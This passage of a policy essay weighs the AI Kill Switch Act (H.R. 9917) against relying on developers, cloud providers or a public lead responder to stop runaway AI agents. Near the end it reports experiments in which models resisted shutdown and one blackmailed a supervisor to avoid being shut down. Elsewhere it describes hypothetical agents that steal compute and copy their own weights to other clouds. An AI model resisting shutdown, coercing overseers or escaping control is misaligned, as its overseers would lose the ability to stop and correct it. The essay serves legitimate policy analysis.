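The bill could increase or reduce this distrust. Washington has shown that it can cut off foreigners without a kill-switch law, so a statute with defined triggers might reassure them slightly. Supporters also expect customers to prefer agents that somebody can stop. But a customer's power to stop its own agent is quite different from a foreign government's power to stop it. H.R. 9917 offers foreign customers little beyond notice "to the extent practicable." Only the developer can ask for reconsideration or petition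 the appeals court, so a German hospital that lost its model would have to rely on the developer to challenge the order.

Thierer adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. If the law leads foreign customers to download Chinese open-weight models instead, they will have moved from systems an American company can shut down to copies that only they can shut down. How many would switch is a guess, and the June order provides little evidence because it affected only two models for less than three weeks.

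### Thresholds and minimum standards

The CyberScoop critic argues that revenue and computing cost are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is, and Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047's thresholds on similar grounds. A small company's specialized hacking model might do more harm than a large company's shopping assistant. Supporters can answer that the thresholds identify companies with many users and enough money to build good controls. That is a sensible way to decide who should pay for controls, but it still leaves out a dangerous start-up.

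A fall in cloud prices could also take a model below the computing threshold. H.R. 9917 values a model's computing at the "prevailing" cloud rate but doesn't specify the date of that rate. If a developer used $120 million worth of computing and cloud prices then fell by a fifth, the same computing would cost $96 million. The developer could argue that the law no longer covered its model, even though the model was no safer. CISA revises the definitions each year and could specify the rate at the date of training, but the CyberScoop critic also thinks the bill gives CISA too much discretion. Congress can't fully satisfy both complaints, because someone has to keep adjusting a threshold for it to track danger.

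Thierer expects a "false baseline of safety", in which the companies the law does cover meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Under a kill switch mandate, a company might build the four required abilities, file the paperwork and cancel work on a better method of tracing runaway agents. Guccione doubts that a kill switch would make AI secure by itself, but he sees the baseline as a benefit because it would give every frontier developer an emergency standard to meet.

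Companies are more likely to exceed a legal minimum if they still have something to lose by stopping there. H.R. 9917 gives compliant developers no protection from lawsuits, so they would still have a reason to do more than it requires. Reason cites commercial drones as a warning, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a drone industry while China, which was more permissive, came to dominate the field. Thierer adds that delivering blood by drone, as people do in parts of Africa, is illegal in America. But H.R. 9917 doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the comparison would suit a licensing law better.

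### What the critics would do instead

Bambauer and Nguyen want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The CyberScoop critic would first let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, finish its security standards for agents, after which Congress could require red-teaming, stronger security and clear liability rules. The critic also notes that the bill's exclusion for structured testing may cover the incidents that prompted the bill.

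NetChoice would prefer that governments enforce and update existing law. Medical AI must already follow health-privacy and drug-agency rules, and lenders that use AI must follow credit and anti-discrimination laws. NetChoice cites a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. The authorities prosecuted the person responsible under telecommunications and election law. Existing law can also be used against AI companies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. But a lawsuit takes months, and an agent that is still breaking into computers has to be stopped the same day.

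TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, comes closer to offering an alternative that works during an incident. It points out that a large organization runs thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. The executive recommends that each organization know which passwords and network paths an agent can reach, and be able to revoke that agent's access without affecting other systems. This is good advice, but the ability to revoke access is itself a small-scale shutdown capability, and it resembles the account suspension that H.R. 9917 would require of developers.

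A switch would also be useful under the other proposals. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but if the model is already on sale, somebody has to withdraw it. Liability gives a company a financial reason to build an off switch, though it may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Two days before the June order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Rozenshtein quotes him as also wanting the government to be able to block a model that such testing found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

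A four-person panel that Newsom convened has recommended the whole combination for California. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported on November 18 that the panel wants independent auditors to test models, under a state license that officials could revoke. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency, which H.R. 9917 doesn't require. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting developers hire them, because an auditor who wants more work has reason to please the client. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills from December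 7.

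## The case for relying on developers and cloud providers

Some people would leave incident response mainly to the companies running the models, because their employees are usually best placed to stop a model that misbehaves. These employees have the passwords and the logs, and they know which parts of the system they can switch off without breaking the rest. An official at Homeland Security would have to ask them for help with all of this.

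*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, makes a general version of this argument. It argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI risks in time, because technology is moving faster than regulation and the companies that develop and deploy AI are closest to where the risks originate. Its early findings draw on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises. The paper suggests that developers, cloud providers and companies using AI in high-risk settings maintain a separate AI risk staff and a formal route for passing warnings upward. A smaller business could start with an inventory of its AI uses, an executive responsible for them and a procedure for human override. The paper presents private action as a way to fill some gaps in public policy and reinforce it elsewhere, and does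 not recommend that governments step aside.

Reporting deadlines support the point about speed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agent that makes one fraudulent bank transfer a minute could make 1,440 in 24 hours. An agency that depended on these reports could start a day or more behind the developer, unless a victim called the agency first.

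### A response plan for developers

A developer can respond this quickly only if it has prepared. The 2023 paper *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how to prepare and sorts a developer's options into five kinds: restricting users, limiting how often they can use the model, limiting what the model can do, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down. If a developer found that someone had used its model to design a dangerous pathogen, it could suspend that account at once, then limit the model to approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model while engineers fixed the problem.

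The paper adapts its four stages from a federal guide to computer-security incidents:

- **Preparation:** the company decides what evidence will trigger a response, who can order it, and what customers such as hospitals will use if the model goes down.
- **Monitoring:** staff and automatic systems watch for those triggers and sort real incidents from false alarms.
- **Execution:** the company contains the damage, works on the cause, and alerts the government and affected customers.
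- **Follow-up:** the company tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring it, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the fault.

Under China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, updated in September 2025, service providers should follow nearly the same sequence, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, stresses that the measures also depend on continuous logging and thresholds set in advance. The draft AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress borrows the paper's term for the graduated measures that CISA would have to consider, but omits most of the preparation and follow-up.

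In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user tells an agent to develop a universal antiviral. At one in the morning, the agent starts stealing computing power by replacing other customers' requests with its own. About 15 percent of requests get unrelated answers, rising to 30 percent over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By five, analysts have concluded that the service has been hacked, but they don't yet know that the model did it. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval.

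An outside agency would have struggled to match that, because the evidence was in the developer's own traffic and the plan already specified who could act. Even so, the shutdown came four hours after the trouble started. A developer may take hours to discover that it should stop a model, even if stopping it takes only minutes. The automatic limit takes effect when 3 percent of responses are unsatisfactory. If the system relies on users' complaints, and only a tenth of unsatisfactory responses reach a person directly, about 30 percent of responses must be unsatisfactory before the limit takes effect.

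O'Brien and colleagues leave open who inside a company should have the authority to stop a model. They mention Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line, and the trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Drug companies paused several of those trials themselves when a participant fell ill, but AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to resume one of its own. An AI law could likewise let a developer's staff stop a model at once but require outside approval to restart it after a serious incident.

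### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that these policies firmly commit the companies to halt or withhold deployment if the safeguards are missing, and name the bodies responsible for decisions. But the policies concentrate on preventing a failure and neglect how companies would coordinate their response to one. For example, they have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of the company but then fails to improve itself further, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

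Anthropic has since given up its general promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the company's earlier policies committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The company has also adopted some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate.

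Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the old version bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open change to a silent one.

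Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing the training of new models, but a much weaker one against shutting down a system that is already attacking someone, because stopping that system ends its part in the attack whatever competitors do. A company could refuse to promise a unilateral pause in development and still promise to shut down any agent it has lost control of.

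The companies mostly make these decisions internally. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, an internal safety group made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision. Google DeepMind's framework that year required an internal governance body to approve the safety argument before the general release of a model with a critical capability. Both procedures are designed mainly for release decisions, which can take weeks, and are less suited to sudden emergencies.

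Outside scrutiny of Anthropic centers on its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external reviews of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees or models. Those logs would be very useful in an incident. But an outsider learns less about a company's ability to stop its models from reviewing a written risk assessment than from watching the company try to stop them.

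Anthropic's own policy says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

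The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will meet regularly to set standards. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

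As these reports describe them, none of the four layers specifically requires the ability to shut a model down. Under the closest provision, according to Infosecurity Magazine, each company is to prevent its models from hacking or from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. A company that takes this seriously needs a way to stop a model that does either anyway, and its auditor could test that control along with the company's others. The signatories could make the accord more useful by adding a shutdown drill to the standards they are writing. However, Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, did not sign.

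### What a cloud provider can see and stop

O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan for developers but argue in an appendix that cloud providers could stop many downloaded copies. Large models need a lot of memory, and running them on rented machines is usually cheaper, so most large-scale deployments are in data centers that cloud companies own.

A provider generally knows a customer's stated name, payment method, and the amount and timing of its computing use. It already bills by the chip-hour, so reporting usage would take no extra work. For higher-risk customers, the paper suggests identity checks, such as when a new customer rents more than 1,000 chips for three months, or over two million chip-hours. Checks at that threshold might catch someone serving a large model to the public, but they would miss a gang running a few agents on a few dozen chips.

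A cloud provider usually can't tell what a customer's model is doing, or why. A busy cluster looks much the same from outside whether the customer is screening new drugs or hacking banks, and customers pay partly for confidentiality. O'Brien and colleagues expect that monitoring a model while it runs on another company's servers may require new technical links and a data-sharing agreement. A provider that offers the model through its own hosted service can see more, because customers' requests go through its software.

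Suppose a bank traces an attack to an internet address that belongs to a cloud provider. The provider can match the address to an account and disconnect it within minutes. But this might also shut down the customer's payroll system or a clinic's appointment software, and at first the provider has only the bank's report as evidence of an attack. If the agent has copies on another cloud, the attack may continue from there. The appendix proposes a direct phone line between law enforcement and cloud providers, and a shared playbook stating what each company can see, what it can stop and when it must inform the others.

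Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, has long allowed suspension when a customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to a third party. Such a clause does not oblige the provider to protect the people a customer is harming. A very large customer may also have negotiated different terms, and the provider will hesitate to cut off a customer that spends billions of dollars a year.

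SB 1047 would have required operators of the largest clusters to keep the ability to cut off a customer's models, but H.R. 9917 places no duty on a company that only rents out machines. Mengesha proposes a lighter measure, a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. Cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each describe in advance what they would do in a given emergency and what evidence would make them act. Comparing the plans might reveal, for instance, that a developer expects its cloud provider to isolate a runaway agent while the provider is waiting for the developer's instructions.

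### Who pays for a shutdown

A company that can stop a model in minutes may still decide not to. For example, suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, from one model, and its engineers see a one-in-four chance that a fault will cause $1 billion of damage to other businesses within a day. The expected damage is $250 million, so shutting down for the day is probably worthwhile unless the outage would badly hurt customers. But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, its expected cost is $50 million, and it saves $87 million on average by leaving the model on.

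The developer also risks losing customers for good and, as O'Brien and colleagues warn, breaking contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime. A rival whose model has the same fault might keep running it and take the developer's customers.

Mengesha argues that the same incentives make firms prepare too little. Managers also resist precise triggers because vague ones leave them more freedom to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors. When a trigger causes too many false alarms, staff lose confidence in it and press the company to relax it.

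Supporters of relying on firms reply that most incidents do not require a full shutdown, and that suspending one account costs a large developer almost nothing. Developers can also write emergency exceptions into their uptime guarantees and arrange backups for customers who need them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of the loss when a company has to withdraw a model. Cibralic and colleagues add that investors, insurers and large customers could demand good risk management before they do business with a developer.

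A developer also has a lot to lose from leaving a dangerous model on. People harmed by the model can sue, and California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Business customers may leave a company that has lost control of an agent. The developer may even be the first victim, since an agent with access to its internal systems could damage its code or steal its weights. In the antiviral case, the model was ruining the service for paying customers, so shutting it down served both the company's commercial interest and the public interest.

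These pressures work best when the harm falls on the developer or its customers. They are weaker when an agent does moderate damage to thousands of strangers who cannot easily find out whose model was responsible. Concern for its reputation can push a company toward or away from a shutdown, because customers whose applications break during one will also blame the developer.

Mengesha proposes a more direct remedy. A company would post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act when one of its own declared triggers was met. In the example above, a bond of more than $87 million would make shutting the model down the cheaper choice. But someone outside the company would have to hold the money and decide whether the company should have acted.

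## The case for a public lead responder

Supporters of a public lead responder think that stopping a model is only one of the jobs in an emergency. For example, someone also has to work out that three separate break-ins have the same cause, or get a cloud company that has done nothing wrong to disconnect a customer. A developer can do some of this work but has no authority over most of the other people involved.

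### Eight tasks besides stopping the model

| Task | Developer | Cloud provider | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link reports from separate victims | Only reports that reach it | Only attacks from its own machines | Can collect reports from everyone |
| Establish that an AI is responsible | Yes, if the model is its own and it kept logs | Can identify the account, but rarely what the software is doing | Needs the firms' records, and can demand them if the law allows |
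| Warn others | Its customers | Its customers | Everyone else |
| Compel firms that host the system but are not at fault | Only if a contract allows it | No | Only a public body, given a legal power |
| Assist victims | Can share logs and technical clues | Can restore its customers' machines | Can help victims who are customers of neither |
| Contact foreign governments | Can pass on facts | Can pass on facts | Only a public body can speak for its country |
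| Inform the public | About its own product | About its own service | About the whole emergency |
| Decide when it is safe to restart | For its own model | For its own machines | Only a public body can overrule a firm that restarts too soon |

Only a government can compel action or conduct official diplomacy, but the other tasks don't require one. A large security company could link reports from its own clients, and any firm can publish a warning. The stronger argument for a lead responder is that the tasks depend on one another. Nobody knows which developer to call until someone has identified whose AI is responsible, and a restart is unsafe if another company is still running a copy.

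Officials also have to know who is responsible for an attack before they can choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. A cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and utilities and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China had done it, the players wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. A developer might supply the evidence that identifies the attacker, but it can't decide for the country how to respond.

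### What the preparedness studies recommend

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, adapt scenario analysis, which governments use to plan for threats such as terrorism. They write three plausible stories about AI emergencies, list the ways the federal government could detect and respond to each one, and look for gaps. In the first, a company automates its AI research and loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and in the third, people use a published model to develop biological weapons.

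In the first story, some worried employees at the company want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. The paper therefore recommends a hotline with staff who can recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also proposes an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The government would write and rehearse plans with defined triggers, and make clear which agency is responsible for what. In the first 48 hours of the research emergency, it would halt the system's development, secure the weights and bring AI and security experts together.

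The proposed unit would coordinate other departments but not command them, so it falls somewhat short of a lead responder. Wasil and colleagues present their stories as illustrations, and the research emergency depends on AI progress accelerating dramatically. But a hotline and regular drills would be useful even in much smaller emergencies.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues published a broader RAND study a year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They divide the problem into detection, escalation and containment. They find that early detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. They also find no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

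Under their recommendations, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments would consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources. Developers would write and practice escalation procedures and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Because the recommendations divide the work, they support a shared plan more than they support putting one party in charge.

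A lead responder would still need to know when to take over. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. The mildest category covers events below the Department of Homeland Security's economic threshold for national-level events, and a lead could leave those to the companies. However, nobody knows the total damage early on, so the trigger for taking over would have to include early signs, such as an agent running on machines its developer can't reach.

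Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the clearest reason for public authority at the top of the scale. The paper is a conceptual framework that borrows from nuclear strategy, stock-market rules and reactor safety. It sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt:

- **Class 0** affects at most a single data center, and a developer may need no outside help.
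- **Class 1** includes shutting down cloud regions, disrupting networks and disabling robots.
- **Class 2** is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could itself harm billions of people.

A developer can decide to close its own data center, but no private company should decide to cut off a region's internet or power.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. An accident might involve thousands of trading agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. For accidents, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Circuit breakers don't need anyone in charge to trigger them, so a lead responder would matter less in the first minutes of such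 an accident.

Under the framework, as measures against an adversarial system became more drastic, more senior people would authorize them. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because a hidden copy of the system might otherwise start up again when the network came back. Computers would preferably restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers checked them. The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident and confirm what it is, so officials would need other plans for that stage, when they know least about the threat.

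The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, sums up its complaint about current law as "reporting is not response". Several laws now require incident reports, but the organization says no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis, and it wants the United States to write playbooks for AI failures. It also brings officials together with companies and researchers, and reports that its December 2025 roundtable in London drew more than 140 participants (The Future Society, 2026).

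### One attack from two clouds

Suppose a California developer runs an AI agent on machines it rents from a provider called Cloud A. Over a weekend, the agent steals a small software company's password, copies its own model weights into that company's account at Cloud B, and starts a second copy there. Both copies then break into a Rotterdam shipping company at 9 a.m. on Monday local time, which is midnight in California.

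First, assume that the law only requires the developer to be able to shut down its system. By 10 a.m. the shipping company has disconnected its booking system and traced some of the traffic to Cloud A. It complains to Cloud A and to the Dutch cyber authorities, who pass the report to CISA in the United States. CISA forwards it to Cloud A, which sends both messages to the developer's security mailbox. The developer's staff read them at 5 p.m., which is 8 a.m. in California. Within ten minutes they find the agent in their logs and stop it, so the shutdown duty has worked as lawmakers intended.

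But the attack continues from Cloud B. The shipping company assumes a different gang has joined in, because the traffic now comes from another provider and customer. The developer can't see the software company's account. At 8 p.m. it discovers that its weights have left Cloud A, and it asks Cloud B to disconnect the account. Cloud B's lawyers want proof first, because several clinics use the software company's appointment system. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, Cloud B cuts off the account, and the clinics get no warning. By then the agent has used the same flaw to enter a port operator's network in Singapore.

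In the same scenario, suppose the United States has a lead responder with an officer on duty all night, emergency contacts at the large developers and cloud providers, and the legal power to give those companies instructions. The Dutch authorities call at 10:30. A trucking firm in Ohio has already reported a break-in that used the same unusual method, so the officer treats the two reports as one incident. She sends the technical details to the companies and tells them to search their records.

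At noon the developer's on-call engineer finds the agent and stops it without needing permission. The officer asks him whether the weights have gone anywhere else, and half an hour later the engineer finds the transfer to Cloud B. The officer orders Cloud B to isolate the account and preserve its contents for investigators. Her staff call the clinics, which have just enough time to save the day's appointments before Cloud B cuts the connection at 1 p.m. Dutch and American officials send the details of the flaw to other governments, so the port in Singapore can fix it before the agent gets in.

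That evening the developer wants to turn the agent back on. The officer makes it wait until engineers have closed the route the weights escaped through and both cloud providers have searched for further copies. The rest of the developer's service keeps running.

With a lead responder, the attack lasts four hours instead of seventeen. The developer could have achieved some of that improvement without a government by running its own emergency line for victims and cloud providers, which would have let it stop the first copy much earlier. But the order to Cloud B required a government, because Cloud B had broken no rule and had a paying customer to protect.

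The result also depends on the officer's judgment. If she had dismissed the Ohio report as routine, she might have taken much longer to connect the attacks. If Cloud B had been a foreign company with no American operations, she would have had to ask its government for help. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that existing international bodies could prepare for such cases without waiting for a treaty. The UN's office for digital technology, for instance, could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders.

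### Receiving reports, giving orders and leading

A lead responder decides what everyone should do next in an emergency, including companies that are not at fault and agencies with their own chains of command, and stays in charge until the emergency is over. An agency that receives reports may learn of an emergency too late to help, and one that can order a shutdown can make a particular company stop its system, but neither power lets an agency direct the whole response.

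The draft AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security receive reports and order shutdowns, but both provisions apply only to the developers the bill covers. The department could also investigate outside the United States where the law allows. The draft does not expressly limit the subpoena power to covered developers, so the department could probably demand Cloud B's records. But it couldn't order Cloud B to disconnect the account, because Cloud B only rents out machines and so isn't a covered developer.

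Most of the eight tasks would remain unassigned:

- **Linking reports:** the bill requires reports from developers, not from victims, so officials would still depend on ordinary cyber reports to connect separate attacks.
- **Warnings:** a developer under an order must notify its operators and users, but nobody has to notify the system's victims or its likely next targets.
- **Victims, foreign governments and the public:** the bill gives nobody the job of helping or informing them during an incident.
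- **Restarting:** the Secretary could keep a system off by leaving her order in force, but the bill contains no test for when the system is safe.

CISA already does some of this work in ordinary hacking cases by collecting reports, publishing warnings and helping victims who ask. It could presumably do the same when the attacker is an AI agent, but the bill doesn't give it or anyone else authority over the other responders (the FBI, the State Department and the companies).

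Congress could add a section that names a lead responder, lets it give temporary orders to any company hosting the system, and compensates companies that were not at fault. Compensation would matter to Cloud B, which might lose a customer by obeying an order. The developer could keep doing most of the technical work under public direction, as an oil company does after a spill.

### Staff, speed and the existing cyber agencies

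One objection is that the government doesn't know enough to lead. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, finds that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. Many players in RAND's American exercise made the same point about talent. They also expected the government to depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

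A lead responder needs people who can tell whether a company's account is plausible, but it doesn't have to be able to repair a model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

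More money would help, and the Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* calls for Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Even then, the government would have to compete with developers for engineers, so it would probably need to borrow some from companies during an emergency. Engineers from a rival of the developer under investigation would have the right skills but also a conflict of interest.

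Governments can also be slow. In the European exercises, officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, and talks with other countries moved too slowly to help. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence against relying on governments, while supporters can reply that the delays came from decisions officials could have made in advance. Shamir and colleagues recommend agreed thresholds, an independent ability to evaluate models, and international arrangements that can start quickly.

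Neither set of exercises compared a response that had a lead with one that didn't. In the American version, the players already represented the top of the government. They still considered its ability to shut down particular systems poor, and they wanted a detailed plan, secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure. In the second half, after learning that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading worldwide, they also wanted a private channel to China. Giving someone the title of lead responder would therefore achieve little without tools and a plan. The evidence is also limited because the sessions lasted only two hours and recorded what participants thought would help, without testing it.

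A lead responder could make things worse by slowing companies down. An engineer who would have stopped an agent at 3 a.m. might wait for official approval, especially if the company's lawyers thought that approval would protect it from lawsuits. Congress could avoid most of this delay by letting every company stop its own systems without waiting for approval and requiring it to tell the lead immediately afterward. The lead's approval would still be needed for orders to other companies and for restarts.

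The drawback of this rule is that stopping one copy may alert an adversarial system or destroy evidence that leads to the other copies. In the Rotterdam case, investigators might have preferred to find the copy at Cloud B first and disconnect both at once. The lead should be able to ask a developer to wait, but it would be odd to force a company to keep running an agent while it attacked someone.

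A government may also have reasons to hesitate. In the European scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. A lead responder in a department that promotes the AI industry could face the same pressure. For this reason, CISA would be a better choice than the Commerce Department, although both answer to the same president.

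Finally, the United States may already have most of what it needs. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents put the Justice Department in charge of investigations, Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support. It also provided for a group to coordinate the response to the most serious incidents. The Rotterdam attack is a cyber incident whether the intruder is an AI or a person. A new AI emergency agency might delay the response by spending the first hours in a dispute with the existing cyber agencies over who should lead.

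But cyber responders don't normally have to judge whether an attacker can safely be restarted, as somebody must when a developer wants its agent running again. Some AI emergencies would also involve no hacking, such as trading agents that drain a market or a model that helps someone make a pathogen. These differences are reasons to give the existing cyber response system AI specialists, contacts at the developers and power over companies that host a runaway AI.

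They are not reasons to replace it. The cyber field already accepts the idea of a lead. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* recommends that the planning team include a lead entity alongside the other organizations responsible for the response. The objection is therefore a good argument against building a new agency but a weak one against putting an existing agency in charge.

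## Whether a shutdown would reach every running copy

People who would rely on developers and people who want a public body to lead the response disagree first about how much a developer's own shutdown would achieve. That depends mostly on whether the system is running on the developer's machines, on those of a host that follows the developer's instructions, from stolen or escaped weights, or from weights the developer has published. Reporting on the federal bill (H.R. 9917) in July 2026, Semafor warned that clever models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and said models had already tried all three. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments.

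### On the developer's own machines

If every copy is in the developer's data center, stopping inference stops the model, unless the model can interfere. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Palisade Research began publishing in 2025. The experiments eventually covered thirteen models.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes an experiment in which each model had to solve a series of math problems and run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

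When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the researchers specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate dropped to 2 percent only when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

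These results may show only that the models were confused about priorities, since they were told both to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025. When they gave three leading models stronger instructions that also explained how to shut down, the resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied when asked to shut down only after finishing the task. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted then too, so confusion explains the results better than a survival instinct.

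Thorstad also points out that Palisade studied a single task in which the models could do no significant harm, and that once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doesn't think this shows that future models would resist when doing so would lead to a catastrophe.

The confusion explanation is only partly reassuring for lawmakers. In a real incident, the agent will have a task to finish, and its instructions probably won't account for the emergency. An agent that disables the switch to finish its task is as hard to stop as one trying to preserve itself. However, the models in Palisade's tests had access to the shutdown mechanism. A developer can avoid the problem by using a separate system, which the agent can't access, to cut off inference. The agent's motive then hardly matters. H.R.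 9917 doesn't require this separation, although CISA could add it to the capability rule.

Even if the switch is separate from the agent, the agent can still pressure the person who operates the switch. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. A developer can reduce this risk by giving several people the authority to stop a model, so that pressuring one of them isn't enough to prevent a shutdown.

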